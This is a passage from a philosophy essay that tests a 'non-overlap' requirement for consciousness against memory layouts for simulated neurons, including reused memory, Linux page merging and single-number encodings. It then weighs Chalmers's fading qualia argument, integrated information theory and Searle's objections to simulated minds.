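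Engineers could prevent the reuse. Shiller suggests a memory manager that reserves memory for a particular program and ties that program's virtual addresses to fixed physical ones. If the manager gave every neuron enough memory for the whole run, the simulation would meet the over-time version of the requirement, as it did with separate cells.

### Layout 3: merged pages

One frame can also hold several pages at once if their contents are identical. Linux does this by default with memory that a program has asked for but not yet written to. According to the Linux kernel documentation, reads from any such page go to one physical page filled with zeros. A page gets its own frame only when the program first writes to it.

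The three neurons happen to start in 000. If the program leaves the fresh memory as it is and relies on it to contain zeros, then at the start all three neurons are off because of the same frame. Suppose the program writes a value only when the value changes. In the first step it turns *a* on, and *a* gets a frame of its own, while *b* and *c* still depend on the frame of zeros. In the next step *b* gets its own frame too, and the overlap is over. (If the program wrote every value at every step, the neurons would separate at once, since writing a zero also counts as writing.)

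Another Linux feature can make the simulated neurons share memory again. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Samepage Merging* describes a background process that scans memory for identical pages and replaces them with a single write-protected page. If a program then tries to change that page, the system first makes a separate copy for it, so the shared page stays the same. Linux developers originally created this feature to fit more virtual machines (simulated computers with their own operating systems) into one physical computer, since virtual machines often hold copies of the same data.

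If the scan runs after every step of the network, the machine never needs more than two frames to store all three neurons, because a neuron's page has only two possible contents between steps, one for on and one for off.

| State *abc* | Neurons that share the "off" frame | Neurons that share the "on" frame |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | *a*, *b*, *c* | none |
| 100 | *b*, *c* | *a* |
| 110 | *c* | *a*, *b* |
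| 111 | none | *a*, *b*, *c* |
| 011 | *a* | *b*, *c* |
| 001 | *a*, *b* | *c* |

The three neurons have only two possible states, so at least two of them are in the same state and share a frame whenever the scan has finished. The layout therefore violates the state version of the non-overlap requirement.

The neurons aren't completely merged, because each page has its own entry in the page tables. At 100, R(b,t) consists of *b*'s entry and the "off" frame, while R(c,t) consists of *c*'s entry and the same frame. The two overlap in that frame, and the overlap makes a physical difference. If a hardware fault flipped the current values in the "off" frame from 0 to 1, *b* and *c* would both turn on. With separate cells, a fault in *b*'s cell would leave *c* as it was. But the program can still change *b* without affecting *c*, because the system copies the frame before any change.

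A real brain simulation would probably contain little merging of this kind. The feature is off by default, and even when it is on, it merges pages only in areas of memory that a program has marked. The whole page must match, so a difference in a single connection would keep two neurons' pages separate. The system also skips pages that change too quickly, and merged pages that it swaps out are separate when they return to memory.

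The default speed would also be far too slow. The scanner checks 100 pages and then sleeps for 20 milliseconds, which limits it to 5,000 pages a second, so one pass over 86 billion pages would take more than six months. The Linux kernel documentation says these settings were chosen for demonstration, and users can make the scanner much faster. Even with a faster scanner, neurons that change state many times a second are poor candidates for merging.

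Programmers introduce a more common kind of sharing themselves. Shiller mentions artificial neural networks in which many connections have the same strength, so the program may store that number once instead of once for each connection. A brain simulation could do the same with electrical properties that all neurons of one type have in common. Whether this violates the state version of the requirement depends on what counts as part of a neuron's state. We can treat a shared number that never changes as part of the rule for updating the neurons rather than part of their states. This is harder to justify if the number can change during the run and affects what the neurons do next.

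### Layout 4: one number

When pages merge, the overlap depends on which neurons happen to be in the same state. It becomes permanent if we store all three neurons in one number, as in Shiller's Number Mapper. Let

N = (70a + 21b + 15c) mod 105,

where "mod 105" means that we divide by 105 and keep the remainder. For 111 the sum is 106, so N is 1. The eight combinations have these codes.

| State *abc* | N | N in binary |
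|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0000000 |
| 100 | 70 | 1000110 |
| 110 | 91 | 1011011 |
| 111 | 1 | 0000001 |
| 011 | 36 | 0100100 |
| 001 | 15 | 0001111 |
| 010 | 21 | 0010101 |
| 101 | 85 | 1010101 |

The network's usual run is now 0, 70, 91, 1, 36, 15 and back to 0. The other two states, now 21 and 85, still lead to each other. The machine can store the eight successors in a table and look up the next number at each step.

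The multipliers 70, 21 and 15 make the neurons' states easy to recover. Dividing N by 3 leaves a remainder of *a*, dividing by 5 leaves *b*, and dividing by 7 leaves *c*. For example, 91 leaves remainders of 1, 1 and 0, so the state is 110. This works because 70 is a multiple of 5 and 7 and one more than a multiple of 3, and 21 and 15 follow the same pattern for 5 and 7.

The neurons can still take every combination of values, as they could in separate cells, but the seven cells that hold N can't be divided so that some fix *a*'s state and others fix *b*'s. The codes 0 and 1 differ only in the last binary digit, yet all the neurons are off in one and on in the other. Any set of cells that fixes *a*'s state must therefore include the last cell, because the other six are the same in both cases and *a*'s state is not. The same is true of *b* and *c*, so R(a,t), R(b,t) and R(c,t) all contain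 the last cell, which violates the state version.

The overlap comes from the code, as in the Number Mapper. If the code were N = 4a + 2b + c, each neuron would have its own binary digit.

Instead of using the table, the program could calculate the three remainders, put them in separate registers, apply the rules and combine the results into a new N. During each step, *a*, *b* and *c* would briefly have their own registers. But wiping those registers between steps wouldn't disrupt the simulation, so the neurons' states still depend on N.

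This design needs no table, so it is far more practical than the Number Mapper. A simulation of 1,000 neurons could assign a different odd prime to each neuron and store a number of roughly 11,000 binary digits, instead of the 1,000 that separate cells would need. Dividing 1 by any of these primes leaves a remainder of 1, so N = 1 would still mean that every neuron is on, and N = 0 that every neuron is off. All 1,000 neurons would therefore depend on the last digit. Shiller expects that some systems with some of the Number Mapper's features can be built, and this is one of them. Like the Number Mapper, though, it combines the overlap with an unusual code.

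Nobody has a good reason to write a brain simulation this way, but something similar can happen by accident. Some computers encrypt the disk they swap pages to, and common ciphers scramble data in blocks of 16 bytes. The machine needs the whole scrambled block to recover any digit of the original. If a program stores several neurons in the same 16 bytes, they overlap while their only copy is on the disk.

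### Serial machines and overlapping neurons

The four layouts compare with the three versions of the requirement as follows.

| Layout | State version | Over-time version | Mechanism version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate memory cells | meets it | meets it | violates it |
| 2. Reused memory | meets it | violates it | violates it |
| 3. Merged pages | violates it while pages are merged | violates it | violates it |
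| 4. One number | violates it | violates it | violates it |

All four run on a serial computer, so a single processor is enough to violate the mechanism version, but not either of the others. With separate memory cells, the neurons never share the material that holds their states, even though the same circuits update all of them. Running a simulation on a serial computer therefore doesn't by itself make the virtual neurons overlap, unless "overlap" includes sharing the circuits that update them.

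Parallel computers can have overlapping neurons too. Three processors, one for each neuron, could all read the same merged frame or take turns decoding the same number N. Shiller notes that a modern computer may assign each calculation to whichever processor is free, so the processor that updates *a* now might update *b* next. The mechanism version requires each neuron to have its own circuits for the whole run, as in the ring of flip-flops. Shiller also mentions Loihi, a chip designed around neural networks, as an example of hardware that stores connection strengths where it uses them. That doesn't by itself give every neuron its own processing circuits.

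Chalmers's call for distinct physical regions, read as the over-time version, would rule out a simulation that reuses the same memory for different neurons, but not one that gives each neuron its own memory cells. Shiller's separateness constraint, read as the state version, would allow both. On these readings, neither excludes every simulation on a serial computer. Anyone who wants to exclude them all because of overlap needs the mechanism version, and has to explain why shared machinery should matter for consciousness.

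Under the state and over-time versions, the verdict also depends on details that the simulation program doesn't control. While the program runs, Linux can move a neuron's page to another frame, swap it out, or merge it with an identical page in memory that the program has marked for merging. The program still reads the same values from the same virtual addresses, although the reads may take longer. A simulation could therefore meet the state version at one moment and violate it a minute later, with no difference in how its virtual neurons change state.

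## The argument that the requirement wrongly excludes simulated brains

A functionalist who accepts the non-overlap requirement and expects simulated brains to be conscious runs into a contradiction. The following three claims can't all be true.

1. Any faithful simulation of a conscious brain is conscious.
2. Some faithful simulations have only overlapping realizers for their virtual neurons.
3. Nothing is conscious unless each of its functional parts has a realizer that shares no matter with the others.

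A simulation is *faithful* here if each virtual neuron's next state depends on every combination of current states and inputs in the same way as the real neuron's. This definition does not restrict how the computer stores those states. A simulation that was both faithful and overlapping would be conscious by claim 1 and unconscious by claim 3.

One could weaken claim 1 to say that a simulation is conscious if it is faithful and its neurons have separate realizers. But then two computers could run the same simulation, with every neuron going through the same states, and only one would be conscious, because of where it stored the data.

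Claim 2 is the hardest to deny. The three-neuron network stored as a single number is a small faithful simulation with overlapping realizers, and the same method works for any number of neurons. To deny the claim, one would have to find a sense of "distinct parts" in which those neurons have distinct realizers.

Without some condition of independence, a pointer with four positions counts as two interacting parts, and the Number Mapper has a state for every neuron in a brain. Anyone who gives up claim 3, and with it the non-overlap requirement, therefore needs another way to exclude such devices.

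Only the mechanism version of the requirement rules out every simulation on a serial computer, so the number of simulations in dispute depends on which version is used.

### From neurons to silicon

The main support for claim 1 is the principle of organizational invariance. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers defends the principle with his fading qualia argument. (*Qualia* are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.) He supposes that the principle is false and that Robot, a silicon system, has the same organization as he does but no experiences. He then looks for problems in the intermediate cases between himself and Robot.

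Surgeons first replace one of his neurons with a functionally identical chip, and then do the same to a neighbouring neuron. The two chips no longer need to exchange chemicals, so they can be connected in any way that lets each affect the other correctly. The patch of silicon grows until no neurons are left and the system is a copy of Robot. The system's organization and behaviour stay the same throughout.

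Chalmers imagines that throughout the series he is at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, watching players in bright red and yellow uniforms. If Robot experiences nothing, these experiences must either stop suddenly at some point or fade away.

If the experiences stop suddenly, then replacing a single neuron ends a rich field of experience. We could also replace that neuron a few molecules at a time, and then replacing just a few molecules would end it. Chalmers thinks this would require a kind of jump that no known fundamental law contains. He points out that even physical systems that react dramatically to tiny changes pass through intermediate values, which in this case would be faded experiences.

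If the experiences fade, then Joe, a system halfway between Chalmers and Robot, sees a tepid pink where Chalmers saw bright red, hears the crowd as a distant rumble and feels only a slight twinge in his head. Joe still says that the uniforms are bright red and that his head is throbbing, and if beliefs depend on functional organization, he also believes it. He is conscious and perfectly rational, yet wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that Joe's experiences never faded, in which case Robot has them as well.

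John Searle suggested that a patient in this position might notice he was going blind and be horrified to hear his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could be the horrified thought, because the remaining neurons are doing just what they did before and Searle doesn't believe the chips can think.

People who become blind through brain damage and insist that they can see are a more troublesome comparison. Chalmers answers that their ability to form beliefs is impaired, while Joe's works as well as ever. Mogensen reports Block's objection that this answer assumes what it needs to prove. If Joe's introspective beliefs are all wrong, it is natural to say that something in him is malfunctioning, even if his functional organization is normal. Mogensen suspects that Chalmers could repair the argument, because Joe's case is so bizarre,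 but agrees that its assumptions about introspection need more support.

### From many demons to one

Robot does not test the non-overlap requirement, because each chip is a separate object that does its own work. Chalmers gets closer to a serial computer when he applies the argument to Searle's Chinese Room. He starts with a Chinese speaker who is looking at a red apple, and replaces each neuron with a tiny demon. Each demon receives signals from its neighbours, works out how the neuron would have responded and sends out the right signals. Cuda (1985) had already described a similar case, in which homunculi replace the neurons of a man called Fred.

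Next, one demon takes over the work of two neighbouring demons and records each neuron's state on a slip of paper at that neuron's location. The mergers continue until a single demon runs around the skull, reading and updating billions of slips. If this last system had no experiences, experience would have had to fade or stop suddenly somewhere in the series, and Chalmers rejects both possibilities for the same reasons as before. He concludes that the system of slips experiences the red of the apple. The demon himself need not experience it, since he only passes on the influence of one slip to another, and a simple look-up table could do his job.

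The demon corresponds to a computer's processor and the slips correspond to its memory. Only the demons merge in this series, and every neuron keeps its own slip in its own place. The final system therefore meets the state and over-time versions of the requirement and violates only the mechanism version, so the argument challenges only that version. This fits the rest of the chapter, in which Chalmers repeats his stipulation that each element must depend on a separate region. He also describes a simulated brain in which each neuron has a memory location, realized by a voltage at some physical place.

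In his next example, Chalmers moves the records into memory but still keeps them separate. Searle had also imagined that the person in the room memorizes everything, so Chalmers gives his demon a "supermemory" and says that the Chinese speaker's organization now lies in the causal relations between billions of locations inside it. The demon's mind and the Chinese speaker's mind share matter in this example, since the supermemory belongs to the demon, but the non-overlap requirement is about the parts of one mind.

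Defenders of the mechanism version can reply that the slips never act on one another, because the demon carries out every step. They then have to explain what happens when the first two demons merge, leaving one demon with two jobs while billions of neurons still have their own demons. A strict rule implies that this system has already lost the brain's organization.

### Merging the records

A similar series can change the records themselves, although Chalmers doesn't extend his argument this way. Suppose for simplicity that each neuron is either on or off, and that its slip records this as 1 or 0. The demon chooses one neuron as a reference. He then changes what he writes on a second neuron's slip, so that it records whether that neuron differs from the reference neuron (1 for "different", 0 for "the same") rather than whether it is on. He does the same to a third slip, then a fourth, until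 he has recoded them all.

With three neurons in the states 1, 1 and 0, the slips change as follows.

| | Reference neuron's slip | Second slip | Third slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before recoding | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After the second slip is recoded | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After the third slip is recoded | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The demon now has to read both the third neuron's slip and the reference slip to find that neuron's state. If somebody changed the reference slip from 1 to 0, all three neurons would switch to the opposite state. By the end of the series, the state of every neuron in the brain depends partly on one slip of paper, which violates the state version of the requirement. Yet the demon can still represent every combination of states and work out which one comes next, and each step in the series changed the code on only one slip.

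Taken strictly, the state version implies that the system loses the brain's organization at the first recoding, because two neurons then overlap. If experience depends on that organization, it would stop suddenly. A defender could instead treat the two neurons as a single component with four possible states. Each recoding would then make the organization coarser by one component, and experience might fade gradually.

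This defender also has a better answer to the puzzle about Joe than someone who objects to silicon. Chalmers's case against fading depends on Joe having the same judgments as the original person. He doesn't extend it to every system with the right behaviour, because a giant look-up table might have no judgments at all. If overlap destroys organization, perhaps it destroys beliefs too, in which case there would be no false beliefs about experiences.

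The drawback is that recoding some slips of paper would gradually take away a person's belief that the apple is red, even though the neurons' states still depend on one another exactly as before. Many people who doubt that organization is enough for experience think it is enough for belief, and they would have to give up that view too.

### Whether experience could fade unnoticed

The fading qualia argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else. Chalmers denies making the same mistake. He allows that consciousness could come in degrees and argues separately that the intermediate cases are implausible.

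Mogensen thinks vagueness still offers a way out. Suppose an experience *is* a certain pattern of activity across the brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it is *brain* activity, because no exact proportion of living cells makes something a brain. Halfway through, there may be no fact of the matter about whether Joe is having the original vivid experience, but he definitely isn't having a faded one. On this account, Joe never misdescribes a dim pink as a bright red, and no single neuron's replacement takes him from definitely having the experience to definitely lacking it.

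Some philosophers believe that vague words have exact boundaries that we can't discover. On their view, experience would stop suddenly at some point, but Mogensen argues that this would not be so mysterious. If someone repeatedly writes "Kim is wearing brightly coloured yellow socks", pressing more lightly with the pencil each time, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes are just as bright until there is no sentence left to read. Perhaps the physical basis of an experience can decay in the same way while the world it presents stays vivid.

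If surgeons replace all the neurons that carry visual information first, we might expect Joe to go blind while he can still hear, and to insist that he can see. Mogensen avoids this difficulty by assuming that activity in one part of the brain is conscious only because it belongs to a brain-wide pattern, so the neurons that carry auditory information could not support an experience by themselves. Theories that tie consciousness to brain-wide activity fit this assumption, while theories that locate visual experience in local activity at the back of the brain don't. But Mogensen notes that the local theories also make it easier to believe that people can be wrong about their experiences, so they weaken Chalmers's argument in a different way. He is confident that consciousness has vague boundaries but wavers about the holistic assumption, and he doesn't claim to have refuted Chalmers.

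His reply helps biological theories of consciousness more than it helps the non-overlap requirement, because it is vague how many living cells a brain needs but usually clear whether two neurons depend on the same slip of paper. A defender of the requirement could adapt the reply by saying that enough of the neurons need separate realizers, and leaving "enough" vague. But this condition differs from the one Chalmers stipulated, and it would need its own defence of holism.

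A second objection questions whether people would notice losing their experiences. It began as a defence of computational theories of mind against Mark Bishop, who had used neuron replacement to argue against them. Bishop imagined replacing neurons with devices that produce the right outputs in the right order, but would have produced the same outputs whatever signals arrived. The person doesn't notice anything, so by Chalmers's reasoning the final collection of devices is conscious, even though it doesn't respond to incoming signals. *The partial brain thought experiment* (Mallah, 2009) answers Bishop with a case in which surgeons remove parts of a brain without replacing them.

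By extreme luck, the rest of the brain still receives exactly the signals that the missing parts would have sent, so each remaining neuron does what it would have done anyway. The surgeons continue until the sliver of tissue left is too small to support thought or vision. Most of the person's experience must have disappeared by then, but the brain could not have registered the loss at any stage. Mallah concludes that the mind is not a reliable judge of its own consciousness. He thinks this defeats both Bishop's argument and Chalmers's, even though it also removes one of the arguments for computational theories.

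Chalmers can reasonably reply that he claims only that a *rational* being with intact mental machinery would not be so wrong about its experiences, and most of the partial brain's machinery is missing. If the partial brain had needed a different next signal, only more luck could have supplied it, whereas Joe's chips would have responded correctly to any input. Treating Joe as a partial brain assumes that his chips contribute nothing to his experience, which is the point in dispute. Mallah argues that this assumption is consistent, but Chalmers never said it was contradictory. The partial brain does show that some losses of experience would go unnoticed, which makes Joe's situation less bizarre than it first seemed.

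### Virtual machines

A different argument concerns implementation rather than experience. Mallah expects that if a physical system implements a virtual machine (a simulated computer), and the virtual machine implements a further computation, then the physical system implements that computation too. This *simulation principle* would let us ignore the software layers between a brain simulation and the hardware.

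A rule about physical regions can conflict with the simulation principle. Suppose a computer stores the three-neuron network as one number in seven memory cells. Let V be an abstract machine with seven elements, one for each binary digit. The computer implements V without overlap, because each digit has its own cell. V also goes through the right sequence for every state of the network. Because V is abstract, its elements have no location in space, so a rule about spatial regions can't prevent V from implementing the network. The simulation principle therefore implies that the computer implements the network, but the state version of the requirement implies that it doesn't, because all three neurons depend on the last memory cell.

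Mallah thinks spatial separation is too closely tied to physics to belong in a definition of computation. But a defender of the requirement could extend it to abstract machines by saying that V implements the network only if each neuron depends on its own elements of V. Then V doesn't implement the network either, and the conflict disappears. If every neuron has its own digits and every digit has its own cell, then every neuron has its own cells. The defender would have to accept that running a program correctly on a virtual machine isn't always enough to implement it.

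The principle is also a weak basis for rejecting a definition of implementation. Mallah introduces it as a description of how implementation behaves under the simplest rules, not as a separate rule. When he later loosens his conditions so that a machine with one long tape can implement a two-dimensional grid, the principle no longer holds automatically, and he proposes to impose it.

### Consciousness and memory management

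How operating systems handle memory suggests a more direct argument against the requirement. The argument is a reconstruction, and the closest published claim is Chalmers's, that experience would stay constant while the demon moved the records from the skull into its supermemory.

A simulated woman could be describing a simulated apple when someone opens a web browser on the same computer and the computer starts to run short of memory. The operating system then moves one neuron's page into a frame that had just held another neuron's page. Her neurons go through the same states as they otherwise would have. She finishes her sentence in the same words, and she would have given the same answer to any question. But the simulation now violates the over-time version of the requirement. If the operating system instead merges two neurons' identical pages, the simulation violates the state version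 until one of the pages changes. If non-overlap in either version is necessary for consciousness, opening a web browser can make her lose her experience of the apple.

As stated, the over-time version compares every pair of times, including future ones, so a simulation violates the requirement on Monday if the computer reuses a frame on Tuesday. Two computers could be physically identical all day on Monday, and only one would be conscious that day, because of what they did the next day. Considering only the past removes this problem, but two computers in exactly the same state could still differ in whether they are conscious because one had moved a page an hour earlier. This makes the over-time version very hard to defend as a condition on present experience, although it may still be useful for deciding which computations a machine implements over a long run.

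This argument is weaker against the mechanism version. The simulated neurons on a serial computer always share a processor, so moving their memory pages makes no difference. The problem would arise only on a machine with a separate processor for each neuron, if the operating system swapped two neurons' processors.

The argument should rest on the fact that nothing has changed among the woman's neurons, not on her unchanged behaviour. Mainstream functionalists deny that Blockhead has a mind, so they already think that consciousness can depend on internal facts that no conversation would reveal.

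A defender of the requirement can correctly answer that something physical changes when two neurons share a frame, because a single hardware fault can then alter both. But the list of functions that defines a brain's organization doesn't cover hardware faults. Two neurons in a real brain can depend on the same small artery, so that one blockage would kill both, and nobody concludes that they are a single neuron.

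The defender can also object that the whole argument begs the question. Organizational invariance applies only to systems that have the brain's organization, and if that organization requires separate components, the principle doesn't apply to the woman in the computer. Anyone who says that nothing relevant changed when her pages merged is assuming that only the dependencies among her neurons' states are relevant.

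This is a fair objection to anyone who supports claim 1 with organizational invariance alone. It has less force against the series of recoded slips, which applies Chalmers's reasoning directly to overlapping records, though the defender can still avoid the conclusion by denying that the later systems have beliefs. Chalmers introduced the requirement to exclude cases like the pointer device, in which the supposed parts don't interact. When two neurons' pages merge, the processor still looks up each neuron through its own entry in the page tables and uses its value to update the others. The original reason for requiring separate regions therefore doesn't obviously apply to her, and a defender who wants to exclude her needs another reason to think that shared matter is incompatible with a mind.

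## The case for accepting the exclusion

Several philosophers and neuroscientists deny that a brain simulated on a serial computer would be conscious, for reasons that have little to do with neurons sharing matter. Shiller suggests that a computer's stored data may be too passive, or too loosely tied to particular hardware, to play the roles of neurons. Integrated information theory implies that the computer's circuits don't form one conscious whole. Searle thinks that a program can imitate a brain without having the brain's power to cause experience. These objections apply even if every virtual neuron has its own memory cells.

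### Passive data

Shiller thinks the parts of a functional organization need *integrity*, meaning that the material that implements each part should be fairly unified apart from the role it plays. He proposes several constraints of this kind, three of which bear directly on simulated neurons.

One argument for accepting the exclusion is that a system's material should have a fairly simple relation to the states of its parts. Shiller compares an army with a multinational corporation. Satellite photographs reveal a lot about an army, because its state depends mostly on where its soldiers and equipment are. A corporation's debts and assets depend on paperwork and intentions scattered across many offices. He thinks a brain is more like the army, since even a coarse scan gives some idea of what it is doing. He thinks a computer is more like the corporation. The same string of digits in memory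 can be a number, a piece of text or an address, and nothing stored beside it indicates which. To find the digits that belong to neuron *b*, we would have to trace the program's instructions and the page tables.

The other two are causal integration and continuity. Causal integration requires parts to play their roles through their own causal powers. A neuron that releases neurotransmitters acts directly on its neighbours, but a stored value changes only when the processor changes it. Continuity requires a part to depend on the same material over time. A neuron meets this requirement, but a value in reused memory doesn't.

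A system can fail these constraints without any overlap, and it can have overlap without failing them. The table applies them to some of the ways of storing the three-neuron network, and to a guitar string that sounds a note and its octave together. (The verdicts are a reconstruction, not Shiller's own.)

| System | States overlap | Simple relation to material | Parts act through their own powers | Parts keep the same material |
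|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of flip-flops | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Separate memory cells | no | fairly | no | yes |
| Reused memory | no | no | no | no |
| One number | yes | no | no | yes |
| Two notes on one string | yes | fairly | yes | yes |

The strength of each note depends on how the whole string is moving, so the two vibrations share all their matter. But the string's own tension keeps both going, and no outside device has to update them.

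Stored data have some causal influence. When the processor reads a memory cell, the charge in the cell changes the voltage on a wire, and a different charge would have led to a different result. But the cell can't combine the signals from other neurons and work out its own next state. If we count the processor as part of neuron *a*, then *a* can update itself, but we would have to count the processor as part of *b* and *c* too, and the three neurons would overlap. If we leave the processor out, the neurons are separate but none of them can update itself. This dilemma gives the mechanism version of the non-overlap requirement a rationale it otherwise lacks.

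Shiller supports causal integration and continuity with a thought experiment, the Brain Transducer. This machine takes in a frozen human brain, disassembles it, and builds a new frozen brain from new atoms. The new brain is in the state the old one would have reached a moment later if it had not been frozen. The machine then repeats the process with the new brain. The frozen brains go through the same states as a living brain, but Shiller's intuition is that the series would not be conscious. Each frozen brain has separate neurons in the usual places, so this intuition cannot be a reaction to overlap.

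In the example, the neurons are passive and the machine replaces their material at every step. We can separate these two failures by having the machine rearrange the original atoms instead of using new ones. The brain then keeps its material but still can't change by itself. This revised machine closely resembles Chalmers's demon with his slips of paper, so anyone who relies on it must also answer the fading qualia argument.

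Shiller finds the argument from integrity somewhat weak for each of his constraints taken alone, and admits that he has trouble finding clear cases that isolate them. He thinks the transducer example needs only to make it plausible that such a system lacks experience. We can't find out whether a simulated person is conscious by asking her, because she would describe her experiences as we do, whether or not she had any.

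He also thinks that encrypting only the values involved in a simulated brain's pain processing might make the simulation less likely to feel pain while leaving the rest of its conscious life alone, because the relation between those values and the hardware would be less orderly. Some readers will find this hard to accept. If he is right, a simulated patient could scream and beg for help exactly as before, and whether she was suffering might depend on how those values were encoded.

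### Integrated information in circuits

Integrated information theory supports the exclusion with a calculation, so this argument relies less on intuitions about strange machines. We measure how far a system constrains its past and future states as a whole by dividing it and calculating how much difference it would make if one side stopped influencing the other. If some division makes no difference, the system has no integrated information and is not a conscious whole.

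The ring of flip-flops has some integrated information if we treat each flip-flop as one unit. However we divide the ring, each side influences the other, so every cut removes some influence. Suppose instead that *a* copies an outside signal rather than responding to *c*. Signals still pass from *a* to *b* and from *b* to *c*, but nothing returns to *a*. Blocking all influence from *b* and *c* on *a* would change nothing, so this *feed-forward* chain has no integrated information.

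The theory can therefore treat two systems that do the same thing differently. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three devices that count inputs and produce an output after every eighth one. Each has three on/off units and goes through the same cycle of eight overall states, but the units are connected differently in each device. One device is a single whole with a rich causal structure, another is a single whole with a simpler structure, and the third has no integrated information as a whole and splits into two smaller systems. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) reproduces these results.

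All three devices have separate units, so overlap can't explain these verdicts. The example also doesn't count against Chalmers's kind of functionalism. Units with different connections follow different functions, so the devices don't share a functional organization in his sense, even though they behave identically.

A simulation is a better test of the disagreement, because its virtual units can follow the same functions as the originals. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) analysed pairs of functionally equivalent systems, in which a basic stored-program computer simulates the other system. According to *Only what exists can cause* (2022), the simulated system has four logic gates and the computer has 117, and the computer as a whole has no integrated information. The theory therefore implies that the two systems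 don't have the same experience. Findlay and colleagues show that this holds whatever the simulated system does. They infer that a computer could simulate our behaviour, and possibly even the neurons in our brains, without replicating our experience.

This calculation shows only what the theory implies. Nobody has measured the experience of either circuit, and behaviour couldn't confirm the result either. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* acknowledges that a feed-forward system can reproduce the input-output behaviour of any discrete system with feedback, so under the theory a conscious system and an unconscious one could give the same answers to every question.

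The step from 117 gates to a real computer is also an extrapolation. Tononi and Koch, in *Consciousness* (2014), argue that we must analyse the computer's physical components, such as its transistors, not the virtual neurons. They "suspect" that the computer would break up into many tiny systems with little integrated information, because each component in a digital circuit exchanges signals with only a few others.

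Chalmers has asked why the analysis can't use the virtual neurons. An ordinary computer can implement automata that have integrated information, and the theory requires considering every level of description and keeping the one with the highest value. Campero and colleagues answer that integrated information is low at every level, because the virtual units affect one another only through underlying components such as the serial processor. This answer is very similar to the complaint behind the mechanism version.

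Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, object that treating hardware elements as the units is a choice made from outside the system. A system's real units might be combinations of hardware elements. They also question the theory's *exclusion postulate*, which says a system is conscious at only one level of description, though they don't claim it is false. Without the postulate, a simulation might have experience at the level of its virtual neurons, whatever is true of its transistors. But if Campero and colleagues are right that the value is low at every level, dropping the postulate would not be enough, so Kanai and Ma's objection depends mainly on finding better units.

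A functionalist can't defend the non-overlap requirement just by citing the theory. The theory says that two overlapping systems can't both be conscious, but it allows overlap within one system. It attributes the structure of an experience to the causes and effects of many subsets of units, and these subsets share members. In the ring, for example, the pair *a* and *b* overlaps with the pair *b* and *c*.

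It is also unclear whether the theory is a kind of functionalism. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) treats the falsity of functionalism about consciousness as a consequence of the theory. Shiller classifies the theory as an unusual form of functionalism, since it makes consciousness depend on causal patterns and not on what a system is made of. He adds that, surprisingly, it also implies that some complex arrangements of logic gates would be conscious, although they do nothing that looks intelligent.

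### Simulating and duplicating causal powers

Searle's objection is more general. He thinks that brains cause consciousness through their biological powers, and that anything else would need equivalent powers to be conscious. A program that simulates those powers doesn't duplicate them, just as a perfect simulation of a stomach doesn't digest food.

Functionalists can give the same reply that Chalmers gives to the hurricane comparison, that the relevant powers may consist in organization. Kanai and Ma make this reply more exact by distinguishing duplication from what they call *intrinsic realization*. A duplicate has the same physical constitution as the original, while a realization needs only the same pattern of causes and effects. The states in that pattern must actually affect how the machine behaves and responds to interference, so an observer's labels are not enough. They argue that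 anyone who denies consciousness to such a realization has to name the causal structure it lacks.

Kanai and Ma's example shows how demanding this standard is. A system has two on/off variables, *x* and *y*, and an input *u*. At each step, *x* takes the old value of *y*, and *y* becomes 1 if exactly one of *x* and *u* was 1. One machine stores *x* and *y* in two registers and updates them at every step. Another gives the same outputs with a feed-forward circuit that has new components for every step. An experimenter can hold *y* at 1 in the first machine by fixing one register, but in the second she has to fix a series of components, because no single component represents *y* at every step. Kanai and Ma conclude that the second machine doesn't realize the same internal structure, although they leave open whether the difference matters for consciousness.

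This is a better argument for continuity than the Brain Transducer, because it relies on something an experimenter could do to one machine and not to the other. Reused memory falls between the two machines. An experimenter who holds one physical memory cell fixed interferes with different neurons at different times, but if she repeatedly writes to the same virtual address, she always reaches the same neuron. The argument doesn't support the mechanism version. In the first machine, a single update mechanism can write to both registers, and Kanai and Ma still accept that machine as a realization.

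Searle could reply that he doesn't need to name the missing power. Long before people understood nutrition, they knew that a painting of a meal wouldn't feed anyone. But they knew this because they could see that people who had only paintings went hungry. Nobody has a similar check for a simulated brain, because it would report all the experiences that a real one reports. So it is reasonable to ask him to name the power, though if he couldn't, that wouldn't prove that nothing is missing.

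### Overlap inside the brain

The most serious objection to the non-overlap requirement is that human brains may violate it too, which is why Shiller is cautious about separateness. If our brains do violate it, the requirement can't be right, because we know that we are conscious.

A simplified example shows how overlap could arise. Suppose two neurons, P and Q, each respond to both an object's colour and its shape, with the following numbers of spikes per second.

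| Object | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | 20 | 10 |
| Red circle | 10 | 20 |
| Green square | 10 | 0 |
| Green circle | 0 | 10 |

The two rates add up to 30 for a red object and 10 for a green one. P fires faster than Q for a square and slower for a circle. The pair therefore represents both features unambiguously, but neither neuron is dedicated to colour or to shape. If P fires 10 times a second, for example, the object could be a red circle or a green square. If the brain's functional parts are a representation of colour and a representation of shape, these parts share both neurons, and the brain violates the state version.

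Many neurons, particularly in the prefrontal cortex, respond to combinations of features in a task, which neuroscientists call *mixed selectivity*. This makes it risky to assume that each mental function has its own cells. It doesn't prove that the parts relevant to consciousness overlap, because a cell can respond to something without helping to represent it.

Similar evidence counts against continuity. Campero and colleagues report work from Earl Miller's laboratory in which the neurons that maintain a single memory vary from one trial to the next. If a memory is a functional part, it changes its material much as a page moves between frames in a computer. They also describe the philosopher Rosa Cao's argument that the brain's metabolic and informational processes are so intertwined that we can't neatly assign one piece of tissue to signalling and another to keeping the cell alive. Causal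 integration may not hold everywhere either, since Shiller allows that some neural circuits might depend heavily on control from elsewhere in the brain.

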